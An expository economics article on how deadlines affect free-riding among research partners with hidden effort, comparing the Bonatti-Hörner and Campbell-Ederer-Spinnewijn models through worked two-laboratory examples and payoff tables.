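# Deadlines for partners searching jointly for a breakthrough

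## Why partners wait for each other, and what an end date changes

In joint research, several partners look for a result that all of them can use, and each pays for its own part of the search. Because each partner bears the full cost of its work but receives only part of the benefit, it has a reason to work less than the others would like, or to wait and see whether another partner succeeds first. A deadline is among the simplest remedies, because the partners only have to set a date and keep to it, and nobody has to measure anyone's work. Economists disagree about how well deadlines work and what their drawbacks are. The answers matter to anyone who asks rival organisations to solve a problem together, including funders and regulators who would like AI developers to do joint safety research.

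Suppose two laboratories are looking for the same method, which both can use once either finds it. This breakthrough comes at a random time, but sooner on average when the two work harder. Each laboratory knows how much work it has done but cannot see how much the other has done. Economists call this hidden effort.

Suppose a month of work costs a laboratory 7 and adds five percentage points to the chance of a breakthrough, and the method is worth 100 to each of the two laboratories. The month's work then brings the pair an expected 10, so a manager who ran both laboratories would order it. But the laboratory that has to pay expects to get back only 5, so it leaves the work undone. This is free-riding, which means working less because others' effort may deliver the shared benefit. The manager's plan, which maximises the partners' total payoff, is called the team optimum.

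Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed why it is hard for partners to write a better contract when they see only what the team produced and divide all of it among themselves. If output falls short, nobody can tell who slacked, so a rule that deters slacking has to cut every partner's pay by at least what that partner would have saved by slacking. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, shows that, starting from the team optimum, the cuts for n partners add up to roughly n times the lost output. A rule that pays out everything can cut total pay only by the output lost, so it cannot impose cuts that large. Holmstrom's solution is to have an outsider run a scheme that sometimes pays out less than the team produced. In Border's example, every partner gets a fixed sum if the team hits its target and nothing if it misses. A funder who takes the money away on a fixed date does something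 similar, because everyone loses at once and nobody has to find out who was at fault.

The temptation to wait depends on how much a partner gains when the other makes the discovery. Wu (2024), in *Sharing Credit for Joint Research*, finds that researchers ease off and give up too early when they gain too much from a colleague's success, and overwork on failing projects when they stand to lose by it. Two firms racing for a strict patent may well overwork in this way, and a deadline meant to stop them waiting would not address that problem.

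### How failure lowers the belief

The discussion has assumed that the laboratories know the method exists, but usually they would not. Their belief, p, is the probability that the project can succeed at all, given what has happened so far, and every stretch of fruitless work lowers it.

The standard way to track this comes from the literature on strategic experimentation, which studies people who learn from each other's trials of something of unknown worth. Measure effort in units such that, on a feasible project, total effort U fails to produce a breakthrough with probability e^−U. On a hopeless project, failure is certain. Bayes' rule then gives a short formula:

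odds against after failure = odds against before × e^U

At p = 0.8, the odds against the project are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. One unit of effort without success multiplies them by 2.72, to 0.68, and the belief falls to 0.60. A second unsuccessful unit raises the odds to 1.85 and lowers the belief to 0.35. The belief depends only on the total effort, so two laboratories working for one month learn as much as one working for two months.

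Hidden effort complicates this, because each laboratory has to guess part of U. Suppose each is meant to put in half a unit, but one secretly does nothing. The honest laboratory counts a full unit of failed effort and holds a belief of 0.60. The other knows that only half a unit went in, so its odds are 0.41 and its belief is 0.71. The honest laboratory is too pessimistic because it has counted work that never took place.

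### Too little work, and work done too late

Free-riding can lead to two different losses. The partners may do too little work in total before they give up. They may also work too slowly, so that a method they do find arrives later than it should have. In *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005) distinguish these losses as problems with the "amount" and the "intensity" of experimentation.

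In their model the players see each other's effort and share only information: each earns from its own successes, but learns from everyone's. The team optimum is simple. All of them work flat out until the belief falls to a cut-off, and then all of them stop. The cut-off is

p* = μs / [(μ + N)(g − s) + μs]

where N is the number of players, s is what each earns from ordinary work, g is what each would earn from a working method, and μ is the discount rate divided by the rate at which one player at full effort would succeed. Put s = 1, g = 2 and μ = 1. Two laboratories acting as a team should stop at a belief of 1/4, while a laboratory on its own would stop at 1/3.

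When each of the two laboratories acts in its own interest, the symmetric equilibrium that Keller and colleagues derive has them stopping at 1/3, as each would alone. Starting from 0.8, they put in 2.08 units of total effort, compared with 2.48 in the team optimum. If the method exists, they find it with probability 87.5 per cent instead of about 92. The loss of effort is modest in this example, but the search also takes longer. The team would finish in 1.24 units of time. The self-interested pair works at full effort until the belief falls to about 0.46, then slows more and more as it nears 1/3, and never quite finishes the last half unit of effort. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016) explain in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* that total effort is the same for any number of players, and only the delay is longer than for one player alone. The players are still better off than they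 would be alone because they share the cost of the search.

An earlier model, in Bolton and Harris's *Strategic Experimentation* (1999), also found free-riding, but alongside an encouragement effect, in which a player may work harder today to draw others into working tomorrow. That effect requires good news that falls short of a full answer. In the version with breakthroughs, only the breakthrough itself could revive a partner's effort, and by then the player who kept working has nothing left to learn from the partner. Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, report that human subjects' behaviour in such games is consistent with free-riding, although it was less orderly than the theory predicts, as subjects often switched back and forth and sometimes carried on as "lonely pioneers".

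Lateness can arise when the two laboratories share the result itself. Suppose the method is now worth 200 to each, rather than 100. A month of work brings the laboratory that does it an expected 10 for a cost of 7, so it would do the work if it had only this month. With more months to come, it may wait. There is a 5 per cent chance that the other laboratory succeeds in the meantime and spares it the 7, an expected saving of 0.35. But there is also a 5 per cent chance that its own work would have succeeded this month, in which case waiting means another month without the method. The laboratory therefore does better to wait if a month without the method costs it less than 7. Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn (2014) make the same comparison in *Delay and Deadlines*, between the effort a partner's success might save and the delay cost, which is what each partner loses for each unit of time before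 the result is put to use. If both laboratories wait, however, neither can expect the other to succeed, so neither gains by waiting. Both therefore end up working a little.

Economists who study teams call this procrastination, but the word is misleading because in ordinary speech, and in most research on the subject, it means a failure of self-control. *Doing It Now or Later* (Rabin and O'Donoghue 1999) models it as a bias toward the present: people who do not foresee their own future weakness keep putting off a task whose burden is immediate. The laboratories have no such weakness. Without a partner, a laboratory facing 10 against 7 and any loss from delay would start today, whereas a person with a present bias would put the task off with or without a partner.

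Working hardest near the deadline can also be sensible. Külpmann (2015), in *Procrastination and Projects*, assumes that each extra hour of work in a day is harder than the one before, and that nobody knows how much effort the project needs. The partners start with moderate effort because a little may be enough. If that fails, they learn that the project needs more, and they have less time left to do it. Effort therefore rises toward the deadline even when the partners do what is best for the team, so a last-minute rush is weak evidence of free-riding.

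### Three things called a deadline

People use the word for at least three arrangements, and each acts on the choice to wait in its own way.

Funding may end on a set date. Külpmann (2025), in *Projects with uncertain requirements and deadlines*, models a date of this kind, after which the team can no longer complete the project. In the last month before it, the laboratory can no longer wait for its partner to do the job later, so it weighs 10 against 7 and works. The date changes when the laboratory works but does not make the work more valuable to it. If the method is worth only 100, the choice is 5 against 7, and the laboratory stays idle from the first month through the last.

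The partners also have to believe that a cut-off like this will hold. Suppose they start out thinking the project has an 80 per cent chance of being feasible, and they reach the date after one fruitless unit of effort. The chance is still 60 per cent, and both may want to go on. If they expect an extension, they can wait for each other in the last month as they did before. A cut-off therefore has little effect without commitment, which is the ability to keep to a plan when breaking it later looks attractive.

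The date may instead be one on which the partners must make a decision with whatever they have. Campbell and colleagues consider this kind of deadline. The partners must put their joint project to use by that date, and it may be worth something even without a breakthrough. That weakens the pressure to work, especially when the fallback is good. If an old method would give each laboratory 80 of the 200, a breakthrough adds only 120, and a month of work returns 6 for a cost of 7. This kind of deadline also introduces a choice that a simple funding cut-off may not. If success is public, all partners see a breakthrough at once, but if it is private, only the partner who made it knows and can choose whether to announce it immediately or keep it secret until the decision is due.

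Under the third arrangement, work may continue after the date, but a penalty raises the cost of delay, as in many construction contracts. If a month without the method costs each laboratory 5, waiting beats working, because 5 is less than 7. Once the date has passed, a monthly charge of 3 on each laboratory raises that cost to 8 and makes working the better choice. Before the date, the charge affects their choices only through the prospect of being late. This arrangement lets the partners finish a promising project, but each partner's share of the penalty has to be the right size. A joint fine of 3 a month, split equally, would raise each laboratory's cost of delay to only 6.5, and both would go on waiting.

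### Where economists disagree

*Collaborating* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2011) gives the most favourable account of deadlines. It argues that setting a deadline reduces waiting among partners who cannot see each other's effort, and that closer monitoring might not work as well.

Campbell and colleagues attribute much of the gain to secrecy. Partners work harder when they can keep a success to themselves, but finished results then lie unused until the deadline. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, show that secrecy also raises effort in a related setting with no deadline. Players there see each other's actions but not the outcomes, and they never experiment less than they would if outcomes were public. When they do not randomise, they experiment at least as much as is socially optimal, and at most twice as much.

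Others argue that a deadline alone is the wrong tool, or at least must be combined with other measures. Weinschenk (2016), in *Procrastination in teams and contract design*, agrees that teams procrastinate but finds that deadlines bring them no benefit once their contracts are well designed, which may mean treating the partners differently. Wu also proposes a contract, one that rewards the discoverer and the other partners differently. It restores the team optimum even when effort is hidden, whereas equal shares and winner-takes-all do not. Other alternatives or additions to a fixed deadline include milestones, flexible dates and a go-between who handles the partners' information.

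The remaining objection is that partners who hurry to meet a deadline may check their work less. They could then finish early with a method that does not work, which can be worse than finishing late.

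## The case for a deadline when effort is hidden and success uncertain

Bonatti and Hörner argue for deadlines when partners' effort is hidden and they do not know whether their project can succeed. Until the breakthrough comes, the partners' combined effort shrinks but never quite stops, and adding partners lengthens the wait. A 2009 version of the paper lists research joint ventures and academic co-authorship as applications. It adds that splitting the work into successive steps also reduces free-riding, while indivisible tasks and differences between partners lengthen the search.

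A small version of this partnership shows where most of these results come from. A breakthrough is worth 1 to each of n partners. Each unit of effort a partner supplies lowers that partner's payoff by c, and no partner can supply more than m units at a time. Partners discount the future at rate r. If the project is feasible, success arrives at a rate equal to total effort. Success is public. Hörner and Skrzypacz compare the partners to collaborators in different places whose output appears automatically in a shared folder, although nobody can see the hours that went into it.

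In this example, two laboratories start with a belief of 0.8 that the method exists, and c = 0.5, m = 1 and r = 0.1, with time in years. A year of work at full capacity costs a laboratory half of what the method is worth to it and, if the method exists, gives it a 63 per cent chance of success. A benefit that comes a year late loses about a tenth of its value.

The team optimum is again to work at full effort until the belief falls to a cut-off. At belief p, a unit of effort succeeds at rate p and benefits all n partners, so it brings the team np at a cost of c, and the cut-off is c/n. In the example, the team stops at a belief of 0.25, after 1.24 years without success. The probability that it finds the method before then is 0.73. Each laboratory's payoff, its expected benefit minus its own costs, both discounted to the start, is 0.41.

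### What happens without a deadline

A laboratory that postpones a small piece of work by a moment again weighs the effort it may save against the cost of delay. The others succeed in the meantime at rate p times their effort, which saves it c. But the piece would have brought p for a cost of c, and that net gain now comes later, which costs interest at rate r. The gain and the loss balance when

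c × p × (others' effort) = r × (p − c)

With n identical partners, each therefore works at the rate

r(p − c) / ((n − 1)cp)

At the start of the example this comes to 0.075, so each laboratory uses 7.5 per cent of its capacity. Each would do better to wait if the other worked harder than that, and to start at once if the other worked less.

As failures accumulate, p − c shrinks, and so does the interest that a laboratory loses by waiting. Effort falls to 5.2 per cent of capacity after five years, 2.9 per cent after ten and 0.5 per cent after twenty. It never reaches zero, because the less the laboratories work, the more slowly their belief falls toward 0.5, the level at which work would stop being worthwhile. Effort declines because the laboratories are unsure whether the project is feasible. In Campbell and colleagues' model, where the project can certainly succeed, partners work at a low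 but constant rate when successes are public and the deadline is far off.

The probability that the two laboratories have found the method by year t is 0.6 × (1 − e^(−t/5)). It is 11 per cent after one year, 38 per cent after five and 52 per cent after ten, with a limit of 60 per cent. If they succeed, it takes them five years on average. A laboratory without a partner would work at full capacity and reach the same 60 per cent in under seventeen months. It would still prefer to have a partner, because its payoff is 0.260 in the slow partnership, where the partner bears half the cost, and only 0.155 alone.

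More partners make the search slower. Their total effort is n/(n − 1) times r(p − c)/(cp), which falls as n rises. At the starting belief, two laboratories together supply 15 per cent of one laboratory's capacity, three supply about 11 per cent and ten supply about 8. The average wait for a success rises from five years with two laboratories to 6.7 with three and nine with ten. The eventual chance of success stays at 0.60 whatever the number of partners, because they all keep working, ever more slowly, as their belief falls toward the same level.

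Capacity does not appear in the formula, so a funder who doubled the staff of both laboratories would get no extra work out of them. Greater patience does not help either. Partners who mind delay less are more willing to leave the work to each other, so halving the discount rate doubles every wait.

### How an end date brings full effort

Now let the work stop for good at a fixed date, with time s left. Suppose everyone works at full capacity until then. If the project is feasible, a partner can expect the following from the remaining time, after paying for its own effort:

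V = m(n − c)/(r + nm) × (1 − e^(−(r + nm)s))

While the search lasts, the partners together produce successes at rate nm, each worth 1 to every partner, and effort reduces each partner's payoff at rate cm. The terms in r + nm appear because payoffs are discounted at rate r and end with the first success, which arrives at rate nm. V is small when little time is left.

A breakthrough now gives the partner 1 but also ends the search, so it loses the V that it would otherwise have expected. Its own effort therefore brings p(1 − V) for a cost of c. Full effort by everyone is an equilibrium if that return covers the cost at every moment up to the deadline, or, written out in full,

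p − c ≥ p × m(n − c)/(r + nm) × (1 − e^(−(r + nm)s))

With six months left in the example, V is 0.46 and a unit of effort returns 0.8 × (1 − 0.46), or 0.43. This is less than the cost of 0.50, so each laboratory would rather let the other do the work. With 0.354 years (about 4.3 months) left, V has fallen to 0.375 and the return equals the cost. Both laboratories work at full capacity from then on. Their belief falls as they fail, but V falls faster, so working becomes more attractive as the deadline approaches. At the deadline their belief is 0.66, still above the cost.

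This is also the best date to choose. An earlier one throws away time in which both laboratories would have worked willingly. With a later one, they begin by waiting. Given two years, each works at about 7 per cent of capacity for the first twenty months and then at full capacity for the remaining 3.7. (Effort jumps here, instead of climbing gradually as in Külpmann's model, because every unit costs the same.)

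The right deadline depends on how promising the project looks. If the starting belief were 0.95, the laboratories could have a little over six months. If it were 0.6, where a laboratory barely gains from working, they could have only a month and a half.

### What the partners gain and lose

| Arrangement | Work stops after | Chance of success | Payoff to each laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | never | 0.60 | 0.260 |
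| Deadline of two months | 2 months | 0.23 | 0.152 |
| Best deadline | 4.3 months | 0.41 | 0.265 |
| Deadline of two years | 2 years | 0.46 | 0.263 |
| Team optimum | 1.24 years | 0.73 | 0.413 |

Under the best deadline, the laboratories have a 41 per cent chance of finding the method within 4.3 months, a chance that would take about 5.7 years to reach without a deadline. But the deadline also rules out later successes, so the final chance of success is a third lower. The laboratories' payoff rises by only about 2 per cent, which closes about a thirtieth of the gap to the team optimum.

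A deadline raises the payoff so little because partners must be willing to work at the start. A partner works then only if p(1 − V) is at least c, where p is the chance that the project is feasible and V is what the partner expects from the partnership if it is. This means pV cannot exceed p − c, which is 0.30 in the example. The partner's payoff is pV minus what it expects to spend on a project that turns out to be hopeless, so no deadline can raise it to the team optimum of 0.41. If each laboratory expected that much from the partnership, it would prefer to leave the work to the other. With ten partners the limit on pV is still 0.30, while the team optimum rises to 0.70.

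To get past the ceiling, each partner has to gain more from its own breakthrough than from another partner's. Wu's contract sets the reward so that a breakthrough leaves the other partners exactly as well off as if the search had continued without one. They therefore gain nothing by waiting for someone else to succeed. Under a deadline, the partners still share the benefit equally, so most of the free-riding loss remains.

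The laboratories gain from the deadline only because they spend less effort on a method that may not exist. The breakthrough is worth the same to them with or without the deadline. Discounted at their own rate of 10 per cent a year, a 41 per cent chance of a quick breakthrough and a 60 per cent chance of a slow one are both worth 0.40 to each laboratory.

An outside funder who cares only about getting the result may value a deadline quite differently from the partners. Suppose the funder discounts the future at 30 per cent a year, perhaps because the method will be of little use if it comes late. The best deadline is then worth 0.39 to the funder and the open-ended search 0.24. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, the values are 0.41 and 0.55, so the deadline does harm. The case for a deadline therefore depends largely on whether somebody needs the result sooner than the partners do.

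Setting the deadline too early is also much worse than setting it too late. Stopping after two months would cut the payoff to 0.152, far below what the laboratories get with no deadline. Even a date about four days too early would eliminate the gain from having a deadline. A date twenty months too late barely lowers the payoff, because the laboratories mostly wait until it draws near. The later date also gives them a somewhat better chance of success. Whoever sets the date is unlikely to know p and c precisely, and in this example should err on the late side.

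### Why it may not help to watch each other

Making effort visible makes things worse in this model. If each laboratory can see how much the other works, and both choose their effort according to the belief they share, they start at 3.2 per cent of capacity instead of 7.5. They need about nineteen years to reach a 41 per cent chance of success, and each has a payoff of 0.161, barely more than it would get without a partner.

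Hörner and Skrzypacz trace the effect to what a partner learns from seeing someone slack. When a laboratory idles openly, both know that less work than planned has gone into the project without success. They therefore stay more optimistic about the project than if all the planned work had failed, and this optimism makes the partner work harder later. If the laboratory idles in secret, the partner counts the missing work as failed effort and carries on as before.

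A laboratory that secretly idles also tends to return to work, because idling leaves it more optimistic than its partner. In the partnership without a deadline, a laboratory that never worked while its partner kept to the expected pace would get 0.248, less than the 0.260 it gets by doing its part.

This argument depends on how the partners can respond to the effort they see. The two laboratories in the calculation respond only to the belief and never punish past idling. Hörner and Skrzypacz note that in the related model where players share only information, those who can see each other do better by taking turns than by all working at the same reduced pace. A contract can make even better use of visible effort. Wu shows that partners reach the team optimum if they divide the credit according to how hard each was working at the moment of the breakthrough, which requires no records of earlier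 effort. A funder who can pay for observed work should therefore want to observe it, but progress meetings where the partners only learn how busy the others have been could slow them down.

The result also depends on the kind of news the work produces. Bonatti and Hörner (2016), in *Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation*, study users of a risky technology, such as a new drug or a new way of drilling for oil, who learn from public breakdowns instead of breakthroughs. Everyone becomes more confident as long as nothing goes wrong. Each user still has a reason to let others take the risk first, but visible effort now has the opposite effect, because someone who openly tries the technology without mishap encourages the others to try it too.

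When users of a technology that may be unsafe cannot see whether others have started using it, each starts at a random time. A long period without accidents may mean that the technology is safe, or only that nobody else has begun to use it. Users form different beliefs despite seeing the same public record, and they coordinate badly. Bonatti and Hörner find that letting users observe each other improves welfare in this case. The warning against monitoring therefore applies to a search for a discovery, but not to a group of organisations watching for accidents.

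### Stopping while the project still looks good

The most natural objection to a deadline is that it ends projects that are still worth continuing. In the example, the laboratories reach the best deadline without a breakthrough 59 per cent of the time. They then believe that the method exists with probability 0.66, so another unit of effort would bring the two of them 1.33 at a cost of 0.50. Anyone new to the project at that point would continue it.

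Stopping at the deadline means losing the value of the rest of the project, but this loss is smaller than it looks. If somebody could order both laboratories to work at full capacity for as long as the team should, the rest of the project would be worth 0.26 to each. Without such an order, they would go back to waiting for each other, each working at about 5 per cent of its capacity, and the rest would be worth 0.13 to each. The deadline therefore takes only 0.13 from each laboratory. In return, it gets them to work from the first day, provided they cannot grant themselves an extension.

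Stopping a project early can be useful even when there is no partner to wait for. Zhang (2015), in *Deadlines in Product Development*, models a firm that pays one developer, whose effort it cannot see, to work on a product that may not be viable. After a first period without success, both are more pessimistic, so the firm has to promise a larger reward to keep the developer working in the second. But expecting that larger reward tempts the developer to idle in the first period. The firm may therefore do better to commit to ending the project after one period, even when a second would be worth its cost, a commitment it would not need if it could observe the developer's effort.

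Zhang finds that such an early deadline suits a firm better when effort is costly, when success brings the firm little, when the project looked doubtful from the start, or when the firm is impatient and the developer patient. Surprisingly, an early deadline can also be more useful when the developer is highly productive. Failure by a very capable developer is strong evidence against the project, so the reward needed to keep the developer working is especially large.

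Firms do seem to stop projects that their staff would continue. Zhang asked 105 people with experience of product development whether they agreed that some of their company's products were still worth continuing when the deadline came. The average answer was 3.8 on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Companies may have set early deadlines on purpose to get more work out of people, but the result would look the same if they planned badly or if developers were too fond of their own projects. Zhang also cites a study of the computer industry by Eisenhardt and Tabrizi, who found that frequent deadlines sped up product development. This supports the claim about speed, but it doesn't show whether the firms gained enough to make up for the products they abandoned. In the two-laboratory example, that balance was close.

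## The case that deadlines make partners hide their successes

In Bonatti and Hörner's model, all partners see a breakthrough at once, and it ends the search. Real collaborators can often keep a finding to themselves for a while. Campbell and colleagues find that a deadline makes partners who can do this work harder, but also makes them withhold finished results. If the deadline is well chosen, the extra work is worth more than the time lost to withholding.

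Two laboratories again look for a method, and neither sees how hard the other works, but this time they know that the method exists. They may also make more than one breakthrough, and a second success improves the method but adds less than the first. Campbell and colleagues give the example of two researchers who think separately about the same problem. The more ideas they have between them, the more likely their final attempt is to work. Either laboratory may put the method to use at any time, and at the deadline they must use whatever they have. A laboratory can prove that it has succeeded, but not that it has found nothing.

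Suppose the first success is worth 1 to each laboratory, a second adds 0.4 and a third adds 0.16. A year of work at full capacity costs a laboratory 0.5 and yields one success on average. Each laboratory also loses 0.05 for every year before the method goes into use. The laboratories have no fallback and do not otherwise discount the future. A laboratory would work at a cost of 0.5 for the first success but not for the second, which would bring it only 0.4. Once both know of a success, they therefore stop working and put the method to use.

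A manager who ran both laboratories would continue until the second success, because it brings the pair 0.8 at a cost of 0.5, and would then stop. With both laboratories at full capacity, two successes take a year on average. In this team optimum, each laboratory gets 1.4 − 0.5 − 0.05, or 0.85.

### When everyone sees each success

Suppose first that success is public and the deadline is far away. Each laboratory again weighs the effort that its partner's success might save it against the cost of delay. If c is the cost of a year's effort, δ the yearly delay cost and e the partner's effort, the two balance when

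c × e = δ, or e = δ/c

In the example, each laboratory works at a tenth of its capacity. Together they succeed at a rate of 0.2 a year, so the wait averages five years. Each loses 0.25 to work and 0.25 to delay, which leaves a payoff of 0.50. A laboratory without a partner would work at full capacity, finish in a year on average and get 0.45.

A higher delay cost would not hurt these partners. If it doubled to 0.10, they would work twice as hard and finish in half the time, and each would still get 0.50. (A payment that shrinks as time passes can speed up such a team for the same reason.)

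A deadline does bring full effort, but only shortly before it arrives. With s years left and both laboratories working flat out, an immediate success is worth this much more to a laboratory than having none yet:

e^(−2s) + (0.5 + 0.05) × (1 − e^(−2s))/2

The first term is the chance that both laboratories would otherwise reach the deadline without a success. The second is the work and delay that a success now would save. The sum falls to 0.5, the cost of a success, when seven months remain. When more time than that remains, the laboratories again work at a tenth of capacity.

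When success is public and the project is sure to be feasible, no deadline raises the partners' payoff above the 0.50 they get without one. If a laboratory is only just willing to work at the start, its payoff is the value of a success minus the cost of getting one, or 1 − 0.5 = 0.50. If the deadline is so close that the laboratory clearly wants to work, its payoff is lower because the pair may well run out of time.

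### Why a successful partner keeps quiet

Now suppose that only the partner that makes a breakthrough knows about it. *Time to Decide* (Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn, 2011), an earlier version of the paper, shows in a two-move game why that partner might stay silent. The first partner, which may already have a success, either calls for a decision now or waits. If it waits, the second partner chooses how hard to work, and then they decide.

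When partners lose little by waiting, they cannot be relied on to disclose a success at once. If a successful first partner always called for a decision immediately, a second partner who got the chance to work would conclude that the first had found nothing, and would work as hard as possible. A successful first partner would then do better to say nothing and benefit from that work. The same paper mentions donors to a funding drive, who may keep quiet about a large gift so that others do not give less.

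In the laboratory example, let q be the probability that the other laboratory has no success yet. If that laboratory works at full capacity whenever it has no success, a laboratory that hides its own success for a year gains 0.4 × q and loses 0.05, so hiding is worthwhile as long as q is above one eighth. If the other laboratory works at only a tenth of capacity, the gain is at most 0.04, which is less than the loss, so hiding is never worthwhile. Partners therefore hide their successes when they expect each other to work hard.

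If partners stay silent about their successes until the deadline, a laboratory that has found nothing can no longer hope that a partner's success will spare it the work. It worries instead that the partner may already have succeeded, in which case its own success would add only 0.4.

Psychologists have found similar behaviour in groups. Campbell and colleagues cite Wittenbaum, Hollingshead and Botero, who describe group members deliberately withholding information to make the others perform better. Committee members also withhold information to protect a reputation or steer a decision. The laboratories have neither of these motives, because they want the same outcome and share everything they know once the decision is due.

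### How long full effort can last

Suppose successful laboratories stay silent until the date. On that date, one more success is worth q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.4 to the laboratory that makes it, which covers the cost of 0.5 if q is at least one sixth. Earlier work brings the same benefit, because nobody uses the method before the date. A laboratory without a success is therefore willing to work at full effort from the first day, as long as q will still be at least one sixth on the date.

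At full effort, q after t years is e^(−t). It reaches one sixth after ln 6 years, or 1.79. This is the threshold that Campbell and colleagues call X, the longest deadline that keeps both laboratories at full effort throughout. With a₁ and a₂ for the values of the first and second successes, λ for the rate at which a unit of effort produces them and m for maximum effort, it is

X = −ln(q̄)/(λm), where q̄ = (c/λ − a₂)/(a₁ − a₂)

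When successes were public, full effort lasted only seven months. Campbell and colleagues prove that secrecy always lengthens this period. Partners have less reason to keep working when the other may already have succeeded in secret. But secrecy also makes success more valuable, because a partner who succeeds can stop working and benefit from the other's effort, and this second effect is larger.

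X is also the best deadline. At the start, a success would be worth 1 plus a five-in-six chance of the partner's 0.4, less 0.09 for waiting until the deadline. That comes to 1.24, and subtracting the cost of a success leaves each laboratory with 0.74. Under public success, the same calculation started from 1 and could not give more than 0.50. Secrecy raises the maximum because a laboratory now gains more from its own breakthrough than from its partner's. Wu's contract uses money to achieve the same effect.

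The drawback is that finished work lies idle. At the deadline, there is a 69 per cent chance that both laboratories have succeeded without knowing of each other's success, a 28 per cent chance that only one has, and a 3 per cent chance that neither has. The first success comes after about half a year on average, and the method then goes unused for another 1.3 years. For part of that time the other laboratory is still working, but for an average of seven months both have finished and each is still waiting for the other. A go-between who learned of each success in confidence could end the wait as soon as both had succeeded.

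A larger workforce helps these laboratories, but it did not help partners who waited for each other without a deadline. If both laboratories doubled their capacity, they could do the same work in half the time, so the deadline could be about eleven months. The deadline should be earlier if effort costs more and later if successes are more valuable. The delay cost does not affect X as long as it is low enough that partners benefit from hiding a success.

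### What happens if the date is later

Suppose the laboratories have four years instead of 1.79. If they worked full-time throughout, each would end up nearly certain that the other had succeeded, and neither would want to do the last part of the work. If they did less work in total than under the shorter deadline, one more success would be worth more than it cost, and they would want to do more. So each does the same 1.79 years of full-time work, spread over four years, and still has a one-in-six chance of ending with nothing. The extra time brings no extra successes and costs each laboratory 0.05 a year.

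The laboratories must also leave enough of the work until late. If too many successes came early, a laboratory that succeeded would have little left to wait for and would use the method at once. Campbell and colleagues find that many schedules are possible within this limit. With a deadline of 6.67 years, the laboratories might start at an eighth of capacity and climb to three quarters, or do nothing for nearly five years and then work at full capacity. In every possible schedule, at least 70 per cent of the work falls in the second half.

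At some point silence becomes too expensive. A laboratory that succeeded on the first day could expect its partner to add 0.4 by the deadline with probability five sixths, a gain of 0.33. Waiting Y years costs 0.05 × Y. The two are equal at

Y = (1 − q̄) × a₂/δ = 6.67 years

If the deadline is further away than Y, the partnership begins as it does under public success. Each laboratory works at a tenth of capacity, and the first to succeed announces it. When 6.67 years remain, they begin to hide any success. With a deadline ten years away, the open phase lasts three years and four months and has a 49 per cent chance of producing a success. If it doesn't produce one, nobody will announce anything until the deadline.

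| Arrangement | Average wait (years) | Value of the method when used | Cost of work | Cost of delay | Payoff to each laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public success, no deadline | 5.0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Public success, seven months | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Private success, 1.79 years (X) | 1.8 | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| Private success, four years | 4.0 | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
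| Private success, 6.67 years (Y) | 6.7 | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Private success, ten years | 5.9 | 1.13 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Private success, no deadline | 5.0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Team optimum | 1.0 | 1.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

The best deadline closes about 70 per cent of the gap between 0.50 and the team optimum. It does not have to be exact, since any deadline between about six and a half months and 6.67 years leaves the laboratories better off than having none. A deadline of one year gives each laboratory 0.66, and one of three years gives each 0.68. In the example of the uncertain project, by contrast, setting the deadline only four days too early eliminated the gain.

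Without a deadline, secrecy does not help the laboratories, because they reveal their successes at once and earn the same payoffs as if success were public. In Renault and colleagues' setting, by contrast, secrecy raises effort even without a deadline.

### Why an earlier date can mean a longer wait

With no deadline, the wait for the method to come into use averages five years, and any deadline later than five years makes the average wait longer. For deadlines up to Y, the laboratories always deliver on the deadline, so an earlier deadline brings the method into use sooner. At Y the wait is 6.67 years, so moving the deadline forward from the distant future to Y adds 20 months to the average wait.

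The laboratories are slower with a deadline at Y because they disclose their successes later. Without a deadline they work little, but the method goes into use the day one of them succeeds. With a deadline at Y they work more but keep any success secret, so even a success in the first month goes unused for more than six years. The resulting method is better, worth 1.25 on average compared with 1.00 without a deadline. Each laboratory's payoff is 0.50 either way, but a funder who wants a method soon would much prefer to set no deadline.

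The reversal needs a fairly valuable second success, because otherwise the laboratories would not stay silent for long. In general it occurs when

a₂/a₁ > q̄/(1 − q̄)

If the example's other numbers stay the same, a tighter deadline can lengthen the average wait only if the second success is worth more than a third of the first. If it is worth 0.3, Y is 4.3 years, and a tighter deadline always shortens the average wait.

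Campbell and colleagues connect these results with Parkinson's law, the 1955 maxim that work expands to fill the time available. For deadlines between X and Y, the maxim holds almost literally, since the laboratories stretch a fixed amount of work over whatever time they have. With a deadline at or before X, the team also delivers on the last day, but its members may have stopped working long before. If a funder mistakenly took last-day delivery as a sign that teams needed all their time and extended the next deadline, the teams in this model would use the extra time to wait.

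Campbell and colleagues also cite work by Bourgeois and Eisenhardt on executive teams in the microcomputer industry. Teams that decided quickly under strict deadlines used more information and considered more alternatives, and their firms did better. This fits the result that a tighter deadline can lead to a better-informed decision. It is weaker evidence that concealment is the reason, since able executives might be both faster and better informed whatever the deadline.

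### Larger teams

Adding a partner shortens the period for which everyone will work at full effort. When a laboratory has two partners instead of one, either of them may already have succeeded, so after the same amount of time its own success is less likely to be the first. In the example, two laboratories keep up full effort for 1.79 years, but three do so for only eight months.

At those dates the larger team produces fewer successes than the pair, 1.5 on average compared with 1.7, and its chance of having at least one is 87 per cent rather than 97. A funder who wants to be nearly sure of getting a method might therefore prefer the pair. Each partner is still better off in the larger team, with a payoff of 0.80 instead of 0.74, because it does less of the work and waits less for the result.

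Whether a larger team also stays silent for longer depends on the value of the third success. If it is worth nothing, the longest silence falls from 6.7 years to 5.6. If it is worth as much as the second, the longest silence rises to 9.5 years, because a successful laboratory then has two colleagues whose work is worth waiting for.

### Where the gain from a deadline comes from

The two models overlap when the partners see every success and know that the project is feasible, and both then imply that a deadline cannot raise the partners' payoff. In the earlier example of the uncertain project, the gain of 2 per cent would disappear if the partners' starting belief were 1 instead of 0.8.

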